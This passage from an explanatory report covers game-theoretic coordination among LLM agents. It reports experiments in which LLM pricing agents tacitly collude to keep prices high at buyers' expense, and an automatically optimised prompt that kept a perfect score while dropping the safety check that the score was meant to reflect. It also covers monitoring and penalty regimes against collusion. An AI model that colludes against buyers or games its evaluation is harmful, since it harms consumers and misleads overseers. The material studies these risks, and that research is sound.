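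The result reverses in larger populations. With 30 agents who meet in random groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spreads instead at moderate and high risk. The change occurs with as few as seven or eight agents. The winner can also change if agents copy one another less readily or if one of the five models is missing. The 47% figure therefore points to a risk under one kind of competition, but it is a poor forecast for a market whose structure is unknown.

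### From one version, prompt or partner to another

Affonso's figures for successive models suggest that a measurement of how two agents behave may be out of date within a few months. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small "Mini" models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 and 6.3% for GPT-5. The rate for Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Even minor updates coincided with large changes. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. Anthropic's four frontier models were much steadier, at 69% to 72%, but Malenfant's results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggest that this steadiness may not extend to other games or later models.

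More capable models are not reliably better at coordination. In the cat and dog game, Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, which is the best choice without a shared convention, while the far larger Qwen3-Max always turned on the light. Hayler and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but made some smaller models less likely to do so.

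Changes to the prompt can matter as much. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but in only about 5% when the prompt said its partner was an identical copy. In those cases it relied on the light, apparently assuming that a copy would read the signal the same way, but the copies did not always do so. Translating the game into German or renaming the signals also changed several models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the wording and language of a game sometimes matter as much as which model plays it.

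In the collective-risk game, however, two rewordings and a setting that removes most randomness barely changed the average contributions of four of the five models. But important changes may not show up in an average. How often Qwen stopped paying in the last round varied widely with the prompt, and that one payment decided whether its groups succeeded.

Automatic prompt improvement can preserve a good result while removing the behaviour that made it safe. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to raise their score. Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its look-ups fell from 51.1% of decisions to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the best-looking option always being the unsafe one. When Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to how good it looked, success fell to 12.5%, and when the worst-looking option was the unsafe one, it fell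 to zero. Before Malenfant changed which option was unsafe, the agents would have passed a test of whether both choices were right but failed a test of whether both agents looked up the fact.

An agent's measured cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. In Affonso's study, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 39.8%, but Opus played only scripted opponents, while Haiku also played other models. From the second round on, Opus's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. Both models nearly always defected after their opponent defected. If Opus had met Haiku's mix of opponents and responded as before, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time after the first round, compared with 37% for Haiku. This correction removes more than half of the gap, though it is rough because an agent's own behaviour influences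 its opponent's.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, offers a possible explanation for why models cooperate with copies of themselves. Across more than 200,000 decisions, seven frontier models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own as they did with a copy. Cooperation therefore seems to depend on whether the model expects its partner to choose as it does. If so, results from copies might carry over to another company's agent when each agent has good reason to expect similar choices from the other. The researchers nevertheless conclude that current tests give limited guidance about deployment.

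Most of this evidence also comes from models that received a short description of a game and chose between a few options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used models without the tools or added reasoning steps of a full agent. A procurement agent has a long prompt, access to company records and perhaps a memory of earlier deals, any of which could change its choices.

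The experiments therefore support forecasts only for conditions close to those tested, including the same model versions, similar prompts and the same kind of partner. A company can repeat its tests whenever it changes its own agent, but it may have no way of knowing when another company updates the agent on the other side. The new version could settle into a different equilibrium even though the payoffs are the same.

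## Pricing agents, where a good outcome for the agents is bad for buyers

In the checking game, both agents earn most in the safe equilibrium. Sellers that set prices, however, can earn more by making buyers pay more. Economists call it *algorithmic collusion* when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level. The collusion is *tacit* if the programs do this without communicating or agreeing to it.

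### A pricing game with two sellers

Sellers A and B offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If A charges p and B charges r, A sells 13 − 2p + r units, so A loses customers when it raises its price and gains some when B does. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this form, and the numbers here are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

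In a single round, A's profit is (p − 1)(13 − 2p + r), which is highest when p = (15 + r)/4. The only equilibrium is for both to charge 5, and each then earns 32. If both charge 7, each earns 36, the most they can earn by charging the same price. But if its rival charges 7, A can earn 40.5 by charging 5.50, its most profitable price, so both charging 7 is not an equilibrium.

It can survive if the game is repeated. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Suppose each seller charges 7 as long as both have always done so, and otherwise charges 5 forever. Undercutting then earns 40.5 once and 32 in every later round, so neither seller gains by it if

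36/(1 − δ) ≥ 40.5 + 32δ/(1 − δ).

This holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The threat is credible because charging 5 is itself an equilibrium.

The same calculation for a price of 5 + x, with x between 0 and 4, gives a threshold of 9x/(32 + x). A price of 6 needs a discount factor of only 0.27, and sellers who care about the future at all can sustain some price above 5. Harsher punishments would let them sustain higher prices. If the sellers knew which round was the last, both would charge 5 in it. That would remove the threat of punishment in the round before, so they would charge 5 there too, and so on back to the first round. Experimenters therefore usually do not tell the agents how long the game will last.

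*Buyers' surplus* is what the purchases are worth to buyers minus what they pay. It follows from the same demand formula.

| Price both charge | Each seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cost) | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| 5 (one-shot equilibrium) | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 7 (highest joint profit) | 36 | 36 | 108 |
| 8 | 35 | 25 | 95 |

### The standards with buyers left out and put in

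Raising the price from 5 to 7 earns the sellers 8 more in total and costs the buyers 28. A tool such as PRISM-games, which reports the equilibrium with the highest total payoff to the agents, would report the price of 7. An analyst who assumed that the best equilibrium for the agents was also the safe one would then approve the collusive price.

Sellers and buyers both do better at a price of 7 than at 8, so their interests are not exactly opposed. Sellers with a discount factor of at least 0.77 can also get stuck at 8. Some of the language models described below did something similar.

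E-Nash and A-Nash avoid the ranking problem if the property is about the price. For the property "neither seller ever charges more than 5", the answer to E-Nash is "yes", because both sellers can charge 5 forever, but the answer to A-Nash is "no" for any positive discount factor. Raising the limit to 7 changes the A-Nash answer only for impatient sellers, because sellers with a discount factor above 9/17 can sustain prices slightly above 7.

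The price of anarchy and the price of stability depend on whose welfare is counted. If only profits count, a price of 5 achieves 89% of the best possible total and a price of 7 achieves 100%. If buyers' welfare counts too, a price of 5 still achieves 89%, but a price of 7 achieves only 75%. Moving the sellers from 5 to 7 would therefore count as an improvement on the first measure and a loss on the second.

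Theories of equilibrium selection also favour the high price when sellers are patient. Suppose each seller either starts at 7 and punishes undercutting, as above, or always charges 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, their discounted average profits per round are as follows.

| | B starts at 7 | B always charges 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts at 7** | 36, 36 | 31.6, 32.4 |
| **A always charges 5** | 32.4, 31.6 | 32, 32 |

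This is a stag hunt like the checking game, but A needs to be only 10% sure that B will start at 7, compared with two-thirds in the checking game. Starting too high loses A a little profit in one round, while a shared high price raises its profit for many rounds. The high price is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and it stays risk-dominant while the discount factor is above 0.75.

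### How fragile is collusion between language models?

Keppo and colleagues tested these ideas with agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds without communicating or knowing the demand formula. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, either 0.95 ("patient") or 0 ("myopic"). Each condition had ten runs, which ended early if the agents' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

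The experiment used a demand formula common in this field, in which some customers buy nothing if prices are too high. With two sellers and a unit cost of $1, the one-shot equilibrium price is about $1.47, and the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is about $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the one-shot equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic | $1.47 | 0% |
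| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient (prices never settled) | $1.51 | 15% |

The demand formula implies that, at a price of $1.80, the two sellers capture about 91% of the extra profit available from collusion and buyers' surplus falls by about 41%.

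The results for patience and information go in the direction the theory predicts. A myopic seller has no reason not to undercut, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices may not notice when the rival undercuts. In the worked example, if each seller notices an undercut only half the time, the discount factor needed to sustain a price of 7 rises from 0.53 to 0.69. But theory predicts the one-shot price when a patient seller competes with a myopic one, and their prices ended 10% above it.

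When one seller used a smaller model, the price barely fell, but the pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The larger model tended to hold a steady price, and the smaller one learned to follow it. Pairing a language model with a *Q-learning* agent, which learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation, was more disruptive. Those pairs never settled, and they ended 2% above the one-shot price when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8% above it when the agent was still learning.

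Keppo and colleagues report price increases of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers, but they measure all three against the two-seller one-shot price of $1.47. Under their demand formula, the one-shot price falls to about $1.37, $1.33 and $1.31 as sellers join, so the percentages in the table are higher. The three sellers' average price of $2.00 is exactly the one that maximises their joint profit. Additional sellers made collusion harder, but four sellers still ended about as far above their one-shot price, in percentage terms, as two did.

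In a check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, two patient agents averaged $2.31, well above the price that is best for them. At $2.31, they earn only about 7% more than in the one-shot equilibrium, while buyers lose about 84% of their surplus. Making one agent myopic lowered the average to $2.00. Judged by price, this is weaker collusion, but $2.00 is closer to the sellers' best price, so their joint profit probably rose. Mixed patience reduced prices with both models but brought them near the competitive level only with DeepSeek.

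### One model, two price levels

Deployment settings can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of pricing agent from the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The raw-history agent reads a log of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and sets one price per round. The summary agent sees only a summary of how its own prices have performed. It assigns probabilities to 21 possible prices and keeps those probabilities for 25 or 50 rounds.

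In the main market, all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Each unit costs sellers 0.10, and buyers will pay at most 0.36. Prices stayed high when two raw-history agents competed, and buyers kept only 15% of the surplus. With two summary agents, prices fell close to cost and buyers kept 95%. One version of the summary agent had the same profit-focused instructions as the raw-history agent, so the instructions alone do not explain the difference.

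Bichler and colleagues changed one setting at a time in a two-seller market like the one Keppo and colleagues used, to see how each affected prices. They scored prices from 0 at the one-shot equilibrium to 1 at the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit.

- Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the joint-profit level, as did shortening the raw log.
- Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score. So did replacing the log with a summary.
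- Making both of those changes lowered it further, and the full summary set-up scored 0.13.

Each variant had five runs and the results varied widely, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their size.

Hiding a rival's price from an agent does not always protect buyers, however. In one run, a raw-history agent competed with a summary agent that updated every round and could not see its rival's price. The summary agent learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and the market price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds. In another run, where the summary agent could see its rival's price, the average was 0.356, almost the maximum, and the summary agent took 66% of the profit by occasionally undercutting its rival by one step. These were single runs, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

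Bichler and colleagues call these patterns "regimes" and do not claim that they are equilibria. When both sellers charge 0.36, either could nearly double its profit for one round by charging slightly less. Whether undercutting would be profitable in the long run depends on how the other seller would respond, which the researchers did not test. A steady price in a log therefore does not prove that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

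The wording of the prompt also affects prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, using DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4. Two prompts asked for the highest long-run profit, but one warned against undermining profitability, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. With the first prompt, 76% of 21 runs ended above the one-shot equilibrium price, compared with 29% with the second. When Fish and colleagues rewound some runs of the original experiment and inserted worries about a price war into an agent's notes, the agent charged more, which suggests that such reasoning helps to keep prices high.

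### The rivals' models

A company can choose its own model, prompt and data, but not those of its competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) measured how much this matters in markets with four sellers, using a low-cost model from each of four providers, run with little or no reasoning. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The one-shot equilibrium price was $1.33, and the price that maximized joint profit was $2.05. In the third column below, 0% is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and 100% is the highest joint profit.

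| Models in the market | Average price | Share of extra profit captured | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | $1.33 | 0% | 1.02 |
| Highest joint profit | $2.05 | 100% | 0.36 |
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 0.35 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 0.57 |
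| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 0.98 |

A developer who tested DeepSeek only against copies of itself would have seen fairly competitive prices. But with two Gemini sellers present, the DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the extra profit available to them. Gemini always opened at $3.00. Prices then fell, but the models stopped reacting to one another while prices were still high. The evidence for any single pairing is modest, because none of these effects remains statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons. The differences between the four single-model markets are much clearer.

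The GPT market shows why profit alone is a poor measure of harm. Its sellers drifted to prices so high that many customers stopped buying. They therefore earned less than they would have in the one-shot equilibrium, which could look like fierce competition. Four of the 20 Gemini runs got stuck at $3.00 for a similar reason. In both markets, buyers did worse on average than they would have under a profit-maximising cartel.

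Responsibility is also hard to assign. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price high, but DeepSeek earned more by charging a few cents less. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would pick out DeepSeek, which had followed Gemini's high price.

A forecast for one company's agent therefore depends on its rivals' models, what data they see and how many of them there are.

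### Telling agents not to collude, and penalising them

Telling agents not to collude has had very different effects across experiments. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction cut the price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that, with a small DeepSeek model, such an instruction raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and lowered profits, so buyers and sellers both lost. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt reduced prices but did not remove the problem. Charging agents for the expected damages from high prices brought prices close to the one-shot level, and adding another active seller lowered them further.

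*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons of instructions and penalties. It used *Cournot* markets, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Two firms each made two products, and each firm had a lower cost for one of them. They could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in its cheaper product. Six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI played under three sets of rules, with 90 runs for each.

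| Rules | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

In the third condition, a program watched the firms' output for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. This lowered the average score by 1.28 points (1.28 standard deviations) compared with having no rules, and all six pairings improved. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it than without it.

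They reason that a penalty deters collusion if its size times the chance of incurring it is at least the profit from colluding. In the worked example, collusion earns each seller an extra 4 per round, so a penalty that applies a quarter of the time would have to be at least 16. This may explain why fines had little effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, where a copy of the sellers' own language model set the fines at only a few percent of profit.

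The penalties clearly changed what the firms produced, but it is less clear that they helped buyers. The program penalised concentration and specialisation, and the collusion score measures those same two things, not prices. Suppose each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, roughly as in the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate. That counts as severe collusion, but with that experiment's costs and demand, the price would be 57.50, lower than the 63.33 in the one-shot equilibrium, and each firm's profit would be almost the same as in that equilibrium. If each firm instead made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the score would again be severe, but the price would be 70.

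## Changing the game so that fewer equilibria are unsafe

Penalties change the game that pricing agents play. A developer, platform or regulator that can change the game does not have to accept its existing equilibria. How much change is needed depends on the safety standard. If one safe equilibrium is enough, the checking game needs no change because it already has one.

### Is one safe equilibrium enough?

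The argument that it is enough, which also underlies the price of stability, has three premises:

1. Someone can recommend the safe equilibrium to all the agents.
2. Each agent expects the others to follow the recommendation.
3. No agent or group of agents would gain by leaving that equilibrium.

If all three are true, the agents have no reason to play any other equilibrium, so the unsafe ones do not matter. For example, everyone driving on the right would also be an equilibrium in Britain, but few people would call British roads unsafe for that reason.

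A company that owns every agent can largely make the premises true by giving all its agents the same instructions. Rival developers have more trouble, mainly in making each agent confident about what the others will do. In the checking game, an industry body could publish a recommendation to check, and neither A nor B could do better than the 4 each gets when both follow it. But A should follow it only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. B's developer may have ignored the recommendation, or updated its model since endorsing it. A promise from B would not settle whether B will check, for the reason Aumann gave.

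A different premise fails in other games. A regulator can recommend the competitive price of 5 in the pricing game, but both sellers would gain if they raised their prices to 7 together. In Clifton's lopsided game of Chicken, each developer prefers a different equilibrium, so they may not accept the same recommendation.

Chen and Micali conclude in *Rational Robustness for Mechanism Design* (2009) that a design with one good equilibrium offers a "rational hope" of the good outcome but does not guarantee it. That seems right for agents from rival developers, unless something outside the game gives each agent good reason to trust the other.

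### Partial and full implementation

Economists who design rules for auctions, markets and regulation want a particular outcome in each situation, but only the agents know which situation they are in. In this field, rules achieve *partial implementation* if, in every situation, at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome. They achieve *full implementation* if, in every situation, at least one equilibrium exists and every equilibrium gives that outcome. A game with no equilibrium therefore fails full implementation, though it would pass A-Nash.

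Full implementation limits what a designer can aim for. In 1977 the economist Eric Maskin identified a condition, now called *Maskin monotonicity*, that every fully implementable goal must meet if the agents play Nash equilibria. Suppose the designer wants outcome x in one situation, and in a second situation no agent prefers anything to x that it did not already prefer to x in the first. Then the designer must accept x in the second situation too. If x is an equilibrium outcome in the first situation, no agent can get an outcome it likes better by changing its own strategy. That is still true in the second, so x is an equilibrium outcome there too.

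For example, a platform might want agents to run a slow, thorough check when a deal could harm outsiders and a quick one otherwise. If only the agents know which kind of deal it is, and their own preferences are the same in both cases, then any set of rules has the same equilibria in both, so no rules can ensure that every equilibrium leads to the right check. Partial implementation may still be possible, because the agents may have an equilibrium in which they report the risk honestly.

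Under full implementation, agents can also end up playing parts of different equilibria. Suppose ten agents each choose independently between their parts in two safe equilibria. Chen and Micali point out that the number of possible combinations doubles with each agent, so there are 1,024, and only two of them are the equilibria that the designer examined. This problem disappears if each agent has only one strategy left after everyone rules out strategies that are worse whatever the others do. Few mechanisms achieve this, but a payment is enough in the checking game.

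### What it costs to remove the unsafe equilibrium

Suppose a sponsor pays A 2.01 whenever A checks. The payoffs become:

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 6.01, 4 | 2.01, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by checking than by skipping, whatever B does. B can work this out, and its best reply is to check too, although nobody pays it. Both-check is the only equilibrium left. The sponsor spends just over 2 per deal, about half of what the pair gains by moving from both-skip to both-check. Paying B the same amount as well would bring the total to just over 4, which is more than the gain.

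A sponsor could spend less by aiming lower. If payments cannot depend on what the other agent does, the standards cost the following.

| Goal | Payment per deal | Unsafe equilibria left |
|---|---|---|
| A safe equilibrium exists | 0 | Both-skip and the mixed one |
| The safe equilibrium is risk-dominant | Just over 1, split in any way | Both-skip and the mixed one |
| Every equilibrium is safe | Just over 2, all to one agent | None |

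The cost falls much further if the payment can depend on both agents' actions. Suppose B's company promises to pay A's company 2.01 whenever A checks and B skips. Checking is again A's better choice whatever B does. If B checks, A gets 4 by checking and 3 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2.01 by checking and 2 by skipping. B then checks too, so no money changes hands. If B skips by mistake in 1% of deals, the promise costs about 0.02 per deal. The promise would be a liability clause in the contract between the companies. A's company would not need to inspect B's agent, but it would need a reliable record of whether B checked.

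In the early 2000s the economists Ilya Segal and Eyal Winter studied contracts that must work in every equilibrium. They found that when each agent gains more from taking part if others do too, the cheapest such contract may treat identical agents differently. In the earlier group of 11 agents who each deal with all the others, the sponsor has to pay the first agent just over 2, measured in average payoff per deal, so that it checks even if nobody else does. The second agent knows that the first will check, so it needs only 1.7. The next five need 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the last four check unpaid. The total is just over 7.7. Equal payments would have to exceed 2 for every agent, or 22 in all, which is the group's entire gain from checking.

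### Limiting the damage when an agent deviates

The payment to A makes every equilibrium safe, but B could still skip because of a bug. *Safe Implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2023) adds a requirement for such cases. The designer lists the desired outcomes and the acceptable outcomes in each situation. The rules must fully implement the desired outcomes, and the result must still be acceptable if up to k agents deviate from an equilibrium.

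A platform could meet this requirement in the checking game by cancelling any deal unless both agents have checked it. Suppose a cancelled deal is worth 0 to each agent, even if one of them checked. A payment of 0.01 to A, instead of the earlier 2.01, is then enough to make both-check the only equilibrium. If either agent deviates, the deal is cancelled instead of going ahead unchecked.

A platform may not be able to make that threat when a deal is urgent, such as when a hospital is running out of a drug. Gavan and Penta analyse this kind of problem with an example about competition policy. Three firms each have a monopoly in their own country. An authority can keep the status quo, open the markets to competition, or let the indebted firm 3 go bankrupt, in which case firms 1 and 2 split its market and debt. The firms know how high demand is in firm 3's country, but the authority does not.

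| Demand | Firms 1 and 2, best to worst | Firm 3, best to worst | Authority's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Status quo, competition, bankruptcy | Status quo, bankruptcy, competition | Status quo |
| Medium | Competition, status quo, bankruptcy | Status quo, competition, bankruptcy | Competition |
| High | Bankruptcy, status quo, competition | Status quo, competition, bankruptcy | Competition |

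When demand is high, all three firms prefer the status quo to competition, so they could all behave as if demand were low. The authority can prevent this by letting firm 1 or firm 2 trigger firm 3's bankruptcy, which both prefer when demand is high. But either firm could then make the same move when demand is low, and a single mistake would bankrupt firm 3. If that is politically unacceptable, the authority has to drop the threat and accept the status quo when demand is high as well.

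The strictest version requires the desired outcome even after a deviation. If the designer wants exactly one outcome in each situation, this is possible only when that outcome is the same in every situation. Guaranteeing an outcome close to the desired one is much easier. Gavan and Penta show that in many economic settings where outcomes can vary by small amounts, the result can stay as close to the desired outcome as the designer likes, provided fewer than half of the agents deviate.

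### Training the rules against the worst response

These methods require a designer who can work out the equilibria. For more complicated systems, *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) trains the rule-setter by reinforcement learning. It scores each set of rules by the worst coarse correlated equilibrium those rules allow, the loose kind of equilibrium that no-regret learning produces.

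Finding that worst case is NP-hard in general, but in smooth games an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium that is bad enough to be informative. In linear congestion games, for example, it is at least 40% as bad as the worst. The practical version of the algorithm rewards the simulated agents for lowering the rule-setter's score. If an agent's regret rises above a set limit, the algorithm gives more weight to that agent's own payoff. A looser limit also covers agents that make mistakes or have slightly different goals from those the rule-setter expects.

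In random games with three other players, a rule-setter trained against ordinary learning agents averaged 104 when it met agents of the same kind and −232 when it met strongly hostile ones. A rule-setter trained with the new method and a loose limit averaged 221 and −53. Zhao and colleagues also used the method to train a tax policy for a simulated economy, which they scored by multiplying equality by productivity. The policy scored 375, compared with 326 without taxes and 386 for a policy trained in the ordinary way. When the taxpayers were more averse to risk than in training, the new policy scored 164 and the ordinary one 123. A tax formula from economic theory scored 189, so this kind of training does not always produce the most robust rules.

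### Making a clash harmless

Sometimes nobody can remove the dangerous equilibria or even agree on which equilibrium is best. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes changing what happens when agents clash and letting them select equilibria however they like.

In their example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it, and each sends a representative to decide what to do. Each representative can demand the desert or refrain from demanding it, with or without an army.

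| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better for each representative whatever the other side does, so both raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If both demand the desert, there is a war.

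The countries can instead give their representatives new instructions. Neither representative may raise an army, and both must treat the cell where both make demands as if it were worth −3 to each country. The four bottom-right cells now look to the representatives exactly like the four top-left cells. If they would have gone to war, they now both make demands without armies, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got without the new instructions.

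More generally, write Π(G) for the outcome that the representatives reach in game G, and uᵢ for the true payoff of principal i, the party that a representative acts for. A game G′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on G if it is certain that

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i.

The countries do not need to know how likely war would have been. If the representatives would have played the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, so the probability of war would have been 1/16. In that case, the new instructions would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the representatives would never have gone to war, the instructions would not change the outcome.

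The argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose an action if another action is better whatever the other representatives do, and removing such actions does not affect their play. Second, they play equivalent games in the same way, where two games are equivalent if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

Each country also needs protection in case the other still sends an army. It can therefore make its instructions conditional on the other country's instructions matching, and tell its representative to demand the desert with an army if they don't. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under mild conditions, such instructions can form a Nash equilibrium between the principals.

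The checking game has a simpler solution, because both companies want the same outcome. Each can tell its agent to check if the other agent's instructions match its own, and to skip otherwise. If both companies do this, they get 4 each. If only one does and the other's agent always skips, it gets 2, the same as if its own agent always skipped. A company therefore no longer has to be two-thirds sure that the other's agent will check, but the agents must be able to read each other's instructions and rely on them.

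### Programs that read each other

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the idea to principals that do have beliefs about what the others will do. Each principal submits a program that can read the other programs' code. The principals' beliefs may be wrong, so the programs need not form a Nash equilibrium.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants do not agree, there is no meeting and both get 0. Each principal may expect the other to give way and tell its assistant to insist on its favourite slot. A *renegotiation program* handles this in steps:

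1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its original plan.
2. It works out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
3. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out its part. Otherwise it follows its original plan.

If both programs propose slot 3 after a clash, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. But they might propose different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. To address this, in a more flexible version each program specifies a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then picks one result from the overlap.

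DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the principals' beliefs, each principal is willing to use a program that helps to secure a minimum payoff for both. Each principal's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets across all efficient outcomes. An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome would make one principal better off without making the other worse off. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each. The checking game has only one efficient outcome, so the minimum is 4 for each, and the programs would always end up checking.

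### How widely such improvements exist

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies when someone choosing which game the agents will play, such as a regulator comparing two sets of rules, can be certain that one game will turn out better than another, given a list of assumptions about how play in one game corresponds to play in another. Deciding this is coNP-complete in general. Under natural assumptions, including the two above, simple steps are enough to decide it, such as linking the first game to a second and the second to a third. "Better" can also be defined by the regulator's own goals instead of the agents' payoffs.

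*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) measured how often safe Pareto improvements exist in random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. It tested both changed instructions and *token games*, in which the players choose symbols after committing to what they will do for each combination of symbols.

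| Commitments available | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions, as in the desert example | 6.4% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game, and players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token game, and players can pay each other | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make improvements far more common, but in most of those games only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to object, but also no reason to put effort into setting up the agreement. Games between commercial agents are not random, so the percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often companies could use them.

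The method can be extended to nearly every game that is not purely competitive if an outsider puts up money. Take a game of Chicken in which a crash is worth −9 to each driver and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The drivers play it with symbols and commit never to crash in reality. They also sell the outsider a contract under which they pay 24 if the symbols show a crash, which would reduce their total from 6 to −18, the same as in a real crash. In the mixed equilibrium the symbols show a crash once in 36 games, so the contract is worth 2/3. The drivers keep the price of the contract whatever happens, and their expected total rises from 5.33 to 6. The sale must not affect how they play, so they should not learn the price until they have played.

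### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

The assumption that agents play equivalent games in the same way is doubtful for language models. People often use names and context to coordinate, and Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as part of the game. This keeps the theorem valid but makes it harder to apply. Hayler and colleagues found that renaming signals or translating a game changed several models' choices, so a model might not treat "demand without an army" as it would have treated "demand with an army". Developers can test this by running their agents on both versions many times and comparing the results.

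Harmless clashes might also encourage agents to demand more. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, proposes taking part only if the other agent demands the same as it would have demanded from an agent that refused to take part. But the other agent could demand 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to take part, when it would have demanded only 50% from an agent it knew would refuse. The group considers it an open question whether the remedy has to cover this case too.

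Agents that refuse to take part could bargain harder against those that do. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that principals do not expect this to happen. An agent can make it less likely by withholding its fallback offer from anyone who bargains harder against participants. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that some agents may react simply because a counterpart takes part, without examining the exact terms.

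An agreement that beats the default may still not be the best option. A developer that can bind its agent might prefer to bind it to an aggressive demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk attributes this objection to Oesterheld, who calls it a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. Renegotiation partly closes the gap, because a developer can add it to any program, including an aggressive one.

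### What rival developers could agree on

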